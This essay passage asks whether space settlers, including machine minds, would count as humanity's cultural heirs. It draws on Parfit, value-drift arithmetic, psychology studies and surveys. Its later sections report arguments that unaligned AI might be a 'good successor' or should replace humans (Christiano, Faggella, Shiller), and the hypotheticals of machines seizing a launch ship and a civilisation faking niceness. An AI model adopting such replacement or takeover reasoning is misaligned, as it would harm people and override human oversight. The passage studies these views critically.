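The orphans have human parents, but the machines that raised them taught them no human culture, so most people would say that their cultural descent is broken. Yet somebody on Earth designed those machines and the language they taught the children. If design counts as a link in cultural descent, the orphans pass the test. To fail them, the test would have to require that they also inherited some of what people cared about.

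### A test that the maximiser passes

The paperclip maximiser also passes, because humans built it, and so does every machine descended from it. Of the six cases, only the strangers fail. The bare test therefore does little more than confirm that the payload came from Earth, which the senders already knew.

People do rely on the bare test. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes a New York symposium about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived. The researcher reasoned that because AIs have learned from human text, the human spirit will in some sense live on.

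This would be just as true of the maximiser if its builders had trained it on the same text, or of an AI that had studied human writing mainly to learn how to deceive people. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in an inaugural lecture at the University of Edinburgh, compared AI tools that learn from large amounts of human data to mirrors. If the comparison is right, it counts against the researcher's argument, because a mirror has none of the values of the person in front of it, even though every detail of the reflection comes from that person.

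The argument has some merit. Text can pass on values, and most people who live by the teachings of Confucius learned them from books or from someone who had. Heylighen may also be right that language models absorb many human values from their training text. But then the human spirit lives on because of what the AI values, and someone has to examine the AI to find out what those values are, since knowing the text it was trained on isn't enough.

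### Links and chains

An unbroken chain of descent can matter very little if what is passed along it is gradually lost. In *Personal Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1971) imagined beings who are just like us except that they reproduce by splitting in two, as an amoeba does. When one of them, A, splits, both resulting beings have A's character and plans and seem to remember A's life. Each is as close to A as you are to yourself tomorrow. They split in turn, and over time memories fade, new ambitions replace old ones and characters change. Eventually A has descendants who are still linked to A by the chain of splits but remember nothing of A's life, carry out none of A's plans and share none of A's distinctive traits.

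Parfit uses two terms for what has happened:

- *Connectedness* consists of direct relations, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a character trait. It comes in degrees. It also isn't transitive: if C remembers most of B's life and B remembers most of A's, C may still remember hardly any of A's.
- *Continuity* requires only overlapping chains of direct relations. It is transitive, so it reaches from A to the end of the tree however long the tree grows.

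A being at the far end can call A an "ancestral self", but not a past self. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity, at least for these beings. He said that A is as distant from a remote descendant as he was from his own great-great-grandson.

Cultures work in much the same way. Parfit makes the comparison in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), where he says that a nation's survival just consists of continuities, such as those of a people and a political system. The Norman Conquest weakened some of these in England. Once we know which ones and how much, there is no further fact to discover about whether England survived. We can call it the same nation or divide its history into several nations, as historians do when they speak of Anglo-Saxon and medieval England.

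The bare test for cultural descent tests only for continuity, whereas most senders probably want at least some connectedness. Parfit suggests why. He argues that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to say that it matters less, and in extreme cases that it doesn't matter at all. A parent and a remote cousin are both relatives, but few people think they owe both the same help.

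### What a 1% loss does

Suppose the launch generation has 10,000 commitments, and each generation passes on 99% of the original commitments it received and replaces the rest with new ones. Parents and children would hardly notice the difference. After *n* handovers, the surviving share of the original commitments is 0.99ⁿ. After 100 handovers, that is about 37%, or 3,660 commitments. After 1,000, it is about 0.004%, so the expected number of survivors is less than one.

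With a handover every 25 years, 100 handovers take 2,500 years, roughly the time since Socrates, and 1,000 take 25,000 years. If settlers crossed the galaxy in hops of ten light-years and each colony taught the next, the last colony would be about 10,000 handovers from Earth.

| Share kept at each handover | Left after 100 | Left after 1,000 | Left after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Effectively nothing |
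| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The model assumes that every commitment is equally easy to lose and that nothing lost ever comes back, and neither assumption is very realistic. If biology or careful engineering fixed a fifth of the commitments permanently, the share that survived could never fall below a fifth. An archive could also help settlers recover commitments their parents didn't pass on, provided they read it. If each generation kept 99% of the original commitments it received and revived one in twenty of those already lost, the share would level off at about 83%. Reviving just one in a hundred would hold it at half.

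*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026), an essay on what AIs have reason to care about, uses the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to argue that connectedness tends to fade. Under this theorem, if a message passes from one person to a second and from the second to a third, the third can't know more about the original than the second did. Hendrycks concludes that information inevitably degrades along such chains. I think this goes further than the theorem, which allows a message to be passed on without loss. Settlers who copied a text with enough error correction could pass it on 10,000 times without losing a word, though they might come to read it differently.

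### Values that lasted for centuries

Nobody has measured how much of a culture's values survives each generation, but economists have found particular attitudes that lasted a very long time. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) compares German towns where people murdered their Jewish neighbours during the Black Death, in 1348–50, with towns that had Jewish residents but no such attack. Nearly 600 years later, or about 23 generations, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in the towns with a Black Death attack, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was about one and a half times as high. For much of that time many of these towns had no Jews at all, so parents were apparently passing on hatred of people whom neither they nor their children had met. The pattern was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration.

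Another study is more relevant to settlers because it examined whether an attitude persists after people move to a new country. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) tested an old idea that plough farming, which takes a lot of upper-body strength, led societies to see work outside the home as men's work. They found that descendants of plough-using societies have less equal views of men and women today. To separate inherited culture from the effects of laws and labour markets, they looked at children of immigrants who had all grown up in the same country. Although presumably few of these children had ever used a plough, those whose ancestors had used them still held less equal views.

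A known weakness of these studies is that neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, which can make a link with the distant past look stronger than it is. The studies also measure differences between groups, and a difference can outlast most of what the groups once believed. A German town in 1925 had very little in common with the same town in 1349. Still, these results make it hard to believe that values simply disappear within a few centuries. That is only partly comforting, since many senders would gladly have left behind both of the attitudes that survived.

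### Two heirs who reject each other

Isolation can also turn one culture into two. Polynesian settlers reached the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, around 1500, and their descendants became the Moriori. They shared ancestors with the mainland Māori and spoke a closely related language. After some bloody feuds, an ancestor named Nunuku forbade killing. From then on, men could settle quarrels by fighting with sticks, but had to stop at first blood.

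In 1835, about 900 Māori from two tribes displaced by wars on the mainland landed on the islands, where roughly 1,700 Moriori lived. At a Moriori council, some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders decided that Nunuku's law still bound them. The newcomers killed a few hundred Moriori and enslaved the rest. About three centuries of separation had been enough for two branches of one people to hold opposite views about when it was right to kill.

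Colonies could diverge like this without anyone breaking the chain. Suppose two colonies each lose 1% of our commitments at every handover, independently. After 100 handovers, each still has about 37% of our commitments, but only about 13% survive in both. One colony might have kept our love of liberty and lost our pity for the weak, while the other did the reverse. Each could find quotations to support calling itself the true heir of Earth and the other a perversion.

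Both colonies pass the bare test. Many people will find this unsatisfying and ask which colony is really ours. Parfit would reply that the question doesn't need an answer. Identity is one-to-one, so a person who splits can't be identical to two different people. But if you would have survived with only one half of your brain in a new body, it is hard to see how successfully transplanting the other half as well could stop you from surviving. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival can hold between one person and two. By the same reasoning, a second colony at another star doesn't make the one at Proxima any less our heir.

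Hendrycks has a formula that gives a different result. It divides a mind's pattern into pieces of information and splits the credit for each piece among everyone who carries it:

*c*(*i*) = (1/*H*) Σ *H*(*X*)/*n*(*X*)

Here *H* is the information in the whole pattern, *H*(*X*) is the information in piece *X*, and *n*(*X*) is the number of carriers that have that piece. The sum covers the pieces that carrier *i* has. If a single colony carried everything, its connectedness to us would be 1. If an identical colony then landed at another star, each would score 0.5, even though the first colony hadn't changed. Hendrycks wants this because deleting one of a thousand identical AIs then counts as a very small loss. But if we used this measure to test whether our values had reached Proxima, the answer would depend on events light-years away. Each colony would also get the least credit for the pieces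 shared by the most carriers, which could include caring for children.

Branches can also rejoin, and Parfit imagined people who fuse. If one hates red hair and always votes Labour, and the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the fused person might be indifferent to red hair and have no fixed party. In a population that fused every autumn and divided every spring, everyone alive before some date could be an ancestor of everyone alive after some later date. Parfit says that "ancestral self" would then cover too much to be very useful. Human cultures constantly borrow from each other, and colonies within radio range might do the same. After enough borrowing, every colony would descend from every earlier one, and even descent from a particular culture on Earth, such as Iceland's, would no longer distinguish one colony from another.

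### Which lineages spread

Hanson's random walk has no preferred direction, but competition to expand could give value change a direction. Suppose 999 colonies have contented values and one has restless values. In every round, each contented colony founds one new colony and each restless colony founds two. New colonies inherit their founders' values, so the contented group doubles every round and the restless group triples. After 17 rounds the two groups are almost level. The galaxy's 250 billion star systems run out during the 24th round, by which time restless colonies hold more than nine-tenths of them.

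Only the prevalence of each set of values changed in this example. Nobody changed their mind, and every colony is an equally legitimate descendant of Earth. Selection also doesn't require perfect inheritance. If one in every hundred colonies founded by restless ones turned out contented, contented colonies would still make up only about 2% of the total in the long run. Losing 1% at each founding would eventually wear away an ordinary commitment, but it barely affects one that helps its holders multiply. Once no stars are left to claim, the winners' values could stay in place if defending stars really is much easier than conquering them.

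How bad this would be depends on what the restless colonies want. Settlers who want as much music as possible need stars as much as the maximiser does, so they could expand equally fast. This selection mainly works against people who are happy with what they have and people who think most of the galaxy should stay empty. It also removes colonies reckless enough to destroy themselves early. Among ambitious and reasonably careful settlers, it may not favour any particular ultimate goal.

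However, the race might indirectly favour some goals. Settlers who use part of their energy for concerts have less for launching ships, unless they postpone the concerts until the galaxy is full. A colony that postponed them for a million years would be relying on its descendants to remember why they were waiting. An agreement on how to divide the stars, made before anyone left, would remove much of the pressure to race if somebody could enforce it.

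### Would people say it was still us?

Psychologists have tested which changes make people say that someone is no longer the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. In one version of the story he wakes up unchanged. In the others he loses the ability to recognise objects, his memories of his own life, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated how much they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

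| What Jim loses | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Recognising objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| Desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

In another of their studies, 209 people considered a pill that removed a single trait and rated how much it would change the person taking it, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different). Ratings averaged 61% for moral traits, 52% for personality traits and 39% for memories. A later replication succeeded, according to FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies.

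If people judge civilisations in the same way, settlers who had forgotten Earth entirely but were still kind and honest would seem more like us than settlers who knew all our history but had no conscience, even though a test for unbroken descent would rank the second group higher.

Participants may only have meant that Jim was less *like* Jim, as someone might say of a friend after a divorce. *The moral self and moral duties*, a study of what people think they owe to someone who has changed, argues that similarity alone can't explain such findings, but admits that its design couldn't fully separate similarity from identity. The ambiguity may not matter much for a settlement, since on Parfit's view a nation's identity consists only of continuities of various degrees.

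#### Change for the better and change for the worse

De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2015), in *Normative judgments and individual essence*, asked similar questions about groups and other things that aren't people. In one story, most regions of a country called Bellshore teach people to speak their minds freely, and later most teach them to discriminate against anyone different. Other participants read about the opposite change. Other stories involved a band, a university, a conference and a scientific paper. The 234 participants rated how strongly they agreed that the original was gone, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.67 when things got worse and 4.99 when they got better.

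The next experiment used changes that people disagree about. Participants read about a conference and a scout club that had become either more liberal or more conservative. Conservatives were more likely to say that the original no longer existed if it had become more liberal, and liberals were more likely to say so if it had become more conservative. Both correlations were about 0.25, so politics explained only about 6% of the variation in the answers. The participants had all read the same facts about each change, so facts about descent can't explain the difference.

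When people judge whether a group is still the same, their answer depends partly, but not entirely, on whether they like what it has become. De Freitas and colleagues invented a fictional school in Nazi Germany, the Iserlohn Institute, which taught ordinary academic subjects and Nazi ideology. They told some participants that the academic subjects were the school's essence and others that the ideology was. In the story, a new head then dropped one or the other.

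| Described essence | The school drops academic subjects | The school drops Nazi ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 6.00 | 4.45 |
| Nazi ideology | 4.04 | 5.46 |

Higher scores again mean more agreement that it was no longer the same school. When participants believed that the institute had been Nazi at heart, they thought it had changed more if it improved than if it got worse. They did not approve of a school that taught only Nazi ideology, but they thought it had stayed true to itself. Approval seems to affect these judgments mainly when people aren't told what the essence was, because they then assume it was something good.

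Improvement can also make someone seem like a different person. In the pill study, curing someone of paedophilia (70%) or of being a jerk (64%) seemed to change them at least as much as taking away their empathy (64%). *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of related research, reports that moral change in either direction disrupts identity more than memory loss does. The judgment also depends partly on who makes it, since the summary reports that people with more psychopathic traits give morality less special weight, or none.

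All these experiments used short stories about invented people and organisations, and the participants, mostly Americans, answered online. Nobody has asked how people would judge a colony 500 years after it landed. An inspector could take a precaution used in the scout club experiment and show the same history to two panels that want opposite things for the future. If the panels disagree about whether the settlers are "still us", at least some of that disagreement probably reflects what each panel approves of. The senders could also write down, before launch, what they regard as the essence of their culture, so that later judges don't define it by their own preferences.

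Parfit describes a similar case, in which a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as having ceased to exist. Years later, middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to let him revoke it. She may think that she owes her promise to the young man, and that her husband can't release her from it.

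Senders could similarly instruct an inspector not to treat the settlers as their heirs if the settlers ever bring back slavery. That instruction would be clear and might be wise, but the settlers would then fail because of their values, even though their descent from Earth was fully intact.

### Can stricter links save the test?

One fix is to require each generation to keep some minimum share of the previous generation's commitments. Even with a 95% minimum, half of the original commitments could be gone within 14 handovers. To guarantee that half survive 1,000 handovers, the minimum would have to be about 99.93%, which few human families would meet.

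A minimum for each link also penalises fast change, whether good or bad. Suppose settlers who keep slaves come to see that slavery is wrong and abolish it within a generation, giving up 6% of their commitments at once. They would fail the test, while a colony that gradually adopted slavery over 300 years, losing 1% of its commitments per generation, would pass at every step. Comparing each generation with the launch generation would catch the gradual change, but that would be a test of content with a requirement of descent added.

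A more promising repair is to look at how values pass from one generation to the next. *Intransitivity and criteria of personal identity* quotes Parfit's later criterion for being the same person over time, which requires psychological continuity with "the right kind of cause". For a culture, the right kind of cause might be understanding. Settlers would have to learn what their teachers cared about and why, and give those reasons some weight in their own decisions. The orphans fail this test because nobody told them any of this. The maximiser also fails because, although it may know our reasons better than we do, it gives them no weight.

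But much of human culture would fail this standard if every individual had to meet it. The children of immigrants whose ancestors used ploughs had presumably never been persuaded by an argument about upper-body strength. Most people absorb most of their values by imitation, and many could give no better reason for them than that their parents held them too.

The standard is more realistic if it applies to a community. The devout family's village can pass even if most people keep the fasts out of habit, as long as a priest and a few others can explain what the fasts are for and the village sometimes acts on those explanations. The great-grandson who left the church can also pass, since he knew what scripture meant to his great-grandmother and argued with the priest about it for years. The senders would still have to decide how much weight he must give her reasons. If they require too much,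 he fails for having changed his mind, and if a single passing thought is enough, almost anyone who has read her books will pass.

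## Testing whether humans would endorse the descendants

Settlers of another star system pass an endorsement test if a stated group of humans, at a stated time and with stated information, would approve of them. The settlers' values, reasoning and ancestry matter only as much as these judges think they should, so aliens could pass, and so could machines that had forgotten Earth.

Asking whether humans would endorse the descendants avoids the main weakness of a list of values, which is that it can leave out something important. People are often better at recognising a bad outcome than at ruling it out in advance. King Midas didn't think to exclude food from his wish, but he would have rejected the result as soon as he saw his food turn to gold.

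The judges use their actual values, or their considered values if they have had time to talk the case over. (What people would approve after ideal reflection belongs to the test for reflection.)

### One colony, several verdicts

Suppose ten million machine minds live at Proxima. They are gentle and curious, they write music for each other, and they have decided that no humans may join them. A panel of a thousand people hears this and scores the colony on a scale where an empty star system gets 0 and the best successor anyone can imagine gets 100. The panel gives the machine colony 60 and a human colony 75. So it would endorse the machine colony over an empty system, but not over a human colony or the best imaginable successor.

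The score depends just as much on what the panel knows. If the panel learns that the settlers aren't conscious, it might lower their score to 5. If it then learns that they deleted 3,000 dissenters in their first century, it might lower the score below zero. Timing could matter too, since people who had grown up with the colony's music might score the colony higher than the people who launched it would.

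The choice of judges would probably also affect the result. In September 2025, the former congressman Brad Carson told the "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of Sigal Samuel's article, the organiser replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. A panel of symposium attendees would probably also disagree with a panel of the general public about the descendants at Proxima.

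A panel that decides by majority vote may have no consistent view at all. Suppose it has three members:

- Ana would most like a human colony, then the machines, then an empty system.
- Ben thinks humans ruin wherever they settle. He would most like the machines, then an empty system, then humans.
- Chloe wants the star left alone. If someone must go, she would rather it were humans.

By two votes to one, the panel prefers humans to machines, machines to an empty system, and an empty system to humans. This cycle is an example of Condorcet's paradox. The panel has no favourite outcome, so whether it endorses the machines depends on the alternative it is offered. Whoever runs the test has to fix that alternative beforehand.

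People who argue about successors often don't say what the alternative is. Forethought does in its case for handing decisions to reflective AIs. It argues that a handoff only has to be better than what would otherwise happen, which it expects to be far from ideal. This is a much lower standard than requiring the AIs to be the best successors we could build.

### Which AIs would be good successors?

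Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see take over the universe. An aligned AI, in his sense, tries to do what its operators want, so they lose very little by putting it in charge, while an unaligned AI pursues its own goals. Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than take a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth at least 0.9.

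He guessed, without much confidence, that the value in unaligned AIs' own flourishing would make up for about a quarter of what we lose by failing to align them. He thought more work on the question could move this figure to zero or above 90%. If a quarter is right, a universe left to the average unaligned AI would be clearly better than an empty one, but the AI would still fall far short of being a good successor.

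Much depends on what we compare AIs with. Richard Sutton thinks of them as children, and in an article quoted by Slashdot he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Christiano replies to this kind of comparison that we could just as well compare AIs to companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread from star to star, maximising some machine equivalent of profit, and it is far from obvious that anyone should be happy for it. He also argues that deserving kindness doesn't make an AI a good successor. An AI that can suffer deserves kindness, as a toddler does, but that is no reason to give either of them a galaxy.

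#### The simulated civilisation

Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his example, people simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. Nobody designed these beings to want what we want, but they came about in much the same way we did, so it is hard to say why their future would be worth much less than ours.

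If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its world and receive another from whoever was simulating it, and nobody would have to take the 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations could accept a new world and keep the old one. The simulators would therefore have to check that the simulated civilisation was "nice", which includes being willing to hand its world to another nice civilisation. If only one in ten civilisations were nice, the simulators would need about ten attempts, which would take ten times the resources.

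Christiano admits that this is a hopeless way to build an AI. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on his essay written partly with language models, objects that he never says exactly what "nice" means, and that a simulated civilisation could pretend to be nice. To prevent this, the simulators would have to use a fake history to convince the civilisation that it had evolved naturally, which would mean deceiving the people they hoped to trust with everything.

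#### Why wait?

Christiano would prefer to build an aligned AI even if a good successor were ready, because people could then keep thinking before doing anything irreversible. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a successor's future would be ideal, worth 1, and a 20% chance that it would be worthless. Handing over now is worth 0.8 on average. With an aligned AI, people could study the successor for a century, hand over if it turned out well, and otherwise keep a human future worth, say, 0.7. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 on average.

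This assumes that the study gives the right answer and that the aligned AI works. If a failed attempt at alignment is worth nothing, waiting is better only while the chance of failure is below about 15%. This is roughly why Christiano calls a good successor "Plan B". By the same reasoning, senders should hold back a ship whose passengers they can't yet judge, unless somebody worse is about to launch.

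### Arguments for replacing ourselves

Some people would go further and choose a successor over humanity even if humanity were in no danger. Daniel Faggella, the AI entrepreneur who organised the symposium, thinks the purpose of developing AI should be to create a worthy successor. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes his remark from the *Wall Street Journal* that the eternal home of moral value "will not be f\*cking opposable thumbs". But he doesn't welcome every successor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts him among those who explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans, and his January interview with the writer Robert Wright for NonZero Newsletter (2026) covered successions to avoid.

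Faggella is probably right that thumbs aren't what matters, but it is hard to say what does. He calls it "potentia", and a panel would need a definition before it could look for potentia at Proxima. More familiar candidates, such as complexity, give bad results when someone maximises them. One standard measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. Random noise scores highest on this measure, so settlers who maximised it would fill the star system with random noise.

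Futurism criticizes the whole position for treating humans as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that intelligent, conscious beings have an important place in the universe. These views are consistent if consciousness is what matters and machines could have more of it. But anyone who argues this way still needs to explain why the conscious beings already here should make room for them.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if we can give future generations a much better world without sacrificing much ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it. We may one day be able to design artificial creatures with whatever traits we like, including ones that make their lives far better than ours. In that case, he concludes, we should arrange our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. Torres cites the paper as an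 example of the view that our species should die out.

Shiller's argument works best on one planet, where two populations compete for the same resources. With 250 billion star systems in the galaxy, the creatures could have all but one, and we would hardly be in their way. To justify human extinction, Shiller's defenders would have to say that even the last star system should go to whoever would get the most out of it, a principle many people would reject if someone applied it to their house.

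### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, treat human extinction as a tragedy and propose artificial successors as a fallback. They have slow disasters in mind, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, which would leave time to prepare. They start from the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that if nothing beyond Earth has value in itself, then life on Earth contains all the value in the universe, and its destruction would be a loss on a cosmic scale.

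Lavazza and Vilaça take their design from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to impersonate her dying daughter. Each successor would study one person's voice, habits, tastes and affections, and receive that person's memories as stories, images and sounds. All successors would also share a set of traits, such as rationality, an aversion to harming others and a liking for the things humans like. There wouldn't be enough robots to copy everyone, so somebody would have to decide whether to leave out the old, or criminals. Lavazza and Vilaça would give an algorithm a large part in such choices, but it would need criteria, and people would disagree about those too.

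They expect that these robots probably wouldn't be conscious as we are, and accept that much of what we value would then be lost. But they think something of value would remain. The robots might make sacrifices for each other, which would be moral behaviour of a sort, whether or not they had any inner experience. The robots might also restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us.

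*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the proposal, doubts that a world without consciousness would have much value. It asks how many of us would want extra decades of life in a state like sleepwalking, even if we spent them writing a great novel that no one, including us, would ever consciously read. It also suggests that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction, though it concedes that having no plan for the worst case might be irresponsible. It concludes that the case for successors is much stronger if they are conscious, so the proposal's supporters should be working on whether machines can be.

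The sleepwalking example is persuasive about the robots themselves, but less so about the plan to restart life, which only requires the robots to tend that life well. Judges choosing between these robots and an empty planet could reasonably endorse the robots for the sake of the life that might grow there later.

### Consciousness, individuals and force

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander tries to say what separates a future he could accept from one he couldn't. In his good story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly. They have art we couldn't understand, political squabbles and monuments to great robots of the past. In his bad story, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases our records because it can use their atoms.

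Alexander looks for three things in a successor:

- Consciousness. Its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. Anything clever enough to replace us may turn out to be conscious, but it may also be that only a few ways of processing information produce consciousness.
- Separate individuals. Modern AI runs as millions of instances, but it is unclear whether a society of copies would be more like a nation or more like a hive.
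- Art, philosophy and curiosity. Any goal gives a mind some reason to study physics. Music may be an accident of how human brains work, and training an AI hard for one purpose could easily remove it.

He doesn't expect us to escape the choice by merging with machines. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing.

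Even a successor with all three qualities wouldn't fully satisfy Alexander. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and more advanced than we are, yet nearly everyone would use any trick available to stop them. He attributes this to the aliens violating our rights to life, liberty and property, rather than to prejudice against other species. He would be most willing to accept AIs that didn't replace us by force.

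As far as anyone knows, nobody lives at Proxima, so settlers could take it without violating anyone's rights there, but they could have wronged people before they left. If the machines seized the ship from people who were trying to stop the launch, a panel might reject them however well they behaved afterwards. So judges need the colony's history as well as a description of how it lives now.

### Preferring our own kind

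Many people would turn down a successor that was conscious, peaceful and fond of music. They prefer their own kind, much as parents prefer their own children, and they can do so without thinking that AIs are worthless or that humans are the best possible beings. A mother wouldn't let anyone swap her son for a cleverer, kinder and happier boy, and nobody expects her to prove that her son is objectively better. On this view, wanting the future to be human needs no further justification either.

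One reply is that people are right to resist many of their inborn preferences, such as the urge to hurt a rival. People have also used loyalty to their own kind to excuse a great deal of cruelty to outsiders. That is a good reason not to mistreat AIs, but refusing to be replaced isn't mistreatment, so this reply is weak.

It is hard to say who counts as our own kind. Humans 10,000 years from now may be as strange to us as any machine, and some people say they feel no more attached to those humans than to a civilisation of AIs. Someone who has talked to the same AI every day for forty years might count it as family and feel nothing for a distant human descendant.

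Loyalty also gives people less reason to object to what happens at other stars than to what happens on Earth. The mother who won't exchange her son doesn't usually object to other people's children living in the next town. She has a strong reason to resist anything that would push her family out, but a much weaker reason to object to machines at Proxima, unless she wanted her grandchildren to have it.

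#### Torres's charge

Torres counts even indifference to our species' survival as support for extinction. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres compares three groups that want our species to disappear. Philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists want there to be no more creatures like us, while the third group wants posthumans to take our place. Torres considers the third group more dangerous because it includes some of the most powerful people in technology, such as Google co-founder Larry Page.

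Shiller would presumably accept the description, but it is unfair to Lavazza and Vilaça, who want successors only in case the worst happens. For people who would like machines and humans to exist side by side, its fairness depends on Torres's prediction that our species probably wouldn't survive in a world run by posthumans. If Torres is right, endorsing such a world means accepting our extinction, whether or not anyone intends it.

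Disagreements about predictions need different treatment from disagreements about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about whether AI threatens our existence differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Values and definitions mattered more in the arguments about AI companions. One guest didn't dispute that an AI partner could make people less lonely, but questioned whether that counted as the good they were looking for.

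Whether machines would leave us alone is a question of the first kind, since evidence could change people's minds about it. But a panel could know everything about the settlers and still disagree about whether a happy machine at Proxima is the sort of thing we wanted there, which looks more like the argument about companions.

### What surveys have found

Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the state afterwards. If people gradually chose to stop having children while machines took over, going extinct might involve little suffering, and the remaining objection would be to a world without us. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people mind the process or the state.

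The first study surveyed 183 Americans, 78% of whom said that human extinction would be bad. The better these participants expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was. In larger studies, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then judged whether the gap was bigger between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Choosing the second gap implies that extinction is uniquely bad, and that losing the human future matters more than the first several billion deaths. Other participants answered altered versions of the question.

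| Version of the question | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Participants numbered 1,251 in Britain and 855 in the United States. The difference between the American results for the infertility and basic versions could have been due to chance. Among Oxford students, who saw only the first and last versions, the share rose from 37% in the first to 77% in the last.

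Most people care about losing the future once someone points out the loss and says the future would be good. That doesn't tell us whether the future has to be human. In the last version, participants read that after extinction "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Successors might keep both, but participants weren't judging that possibility.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would feel if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. Among 185 Americans, 69% said it would be bad, 6% said it would be good and 25% said neither. Among 143 people in China, the figures were 70%, 9% and 21%. Few people in either group said extinction would be good, but nearly a third didn't say it would be bad. A second American sample of 251 people gave similar answers.

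The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Most pictured a catastrophe full of suffering that killed everyone. A peaceful handover to machines that had read everything we wrote would avoid the pain and might save much of the progress, so some people who call extinction bad might tolerate replacement. Others might think replacement is worse because somebody would have chosen it.

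Opinions about AI and uploaded minds give only indirect evidence of whether humans would endorse their descendants. In a poll reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI would probably cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards. Someone could believe this and still endorse a harmless successor. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that people who believed in an afterlife, or who felt strongly that they mattered in the universe, were more likely to condemn mind uploading. If the same pattern holds for judgments of descendants, people in a religious country and a secular one could reach opposite verdicts on the same colony of uploaded minds.

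An endorsement panel could borrow the method of Schubert and colleagues and change one detail at a time. Five yes-or-no features, such as whether the settlers are conscious, arrived peacefully, remember Earth, live as individuals and would welcome human visitors, give 32 possible colonies. With 200 judges for each, the panel would need 6,400 people, an ordinary number for an online survey. The results would show which features people insist on, though people may react differently to a real colony than to a paragraph about one.

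### Would our ancestors have approved of us?

If we require the launch generation to approve of its descendants, we may be setting a test that human descendants on Earth would fail too. In 1659, the Puritan government of Massachusetts made celebrating Christmas an offence, with a fine of five shillings, and began hanging Quakers. If one of the colony's ministers had heard a description of present-day Boston, where Catholics, Jews and atheists do as they please, women preach, men marry men, and shops play carols from November, he would probably have said that the colony had failed. Yet nobody had left the planet or handed anything over to a machine.

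His verdict might soften if he knew more. Parents in Boston now very rarely bury a child, and he may have buried several. It would also depend on the alternative. He would surely prefer a godly Boston to the real one, but he might hesitate to choose between the real one and no descendants at all.

Under an endorsement test, the minister's disapproval counts even if we think he was wrong, and by his own standards his values didn't survive in modern Boston. Most of us are glad they didn't. Senders who suspect they are as mistaken about something as he was about Quakers have a good reason not to make their own approval the condition for success.

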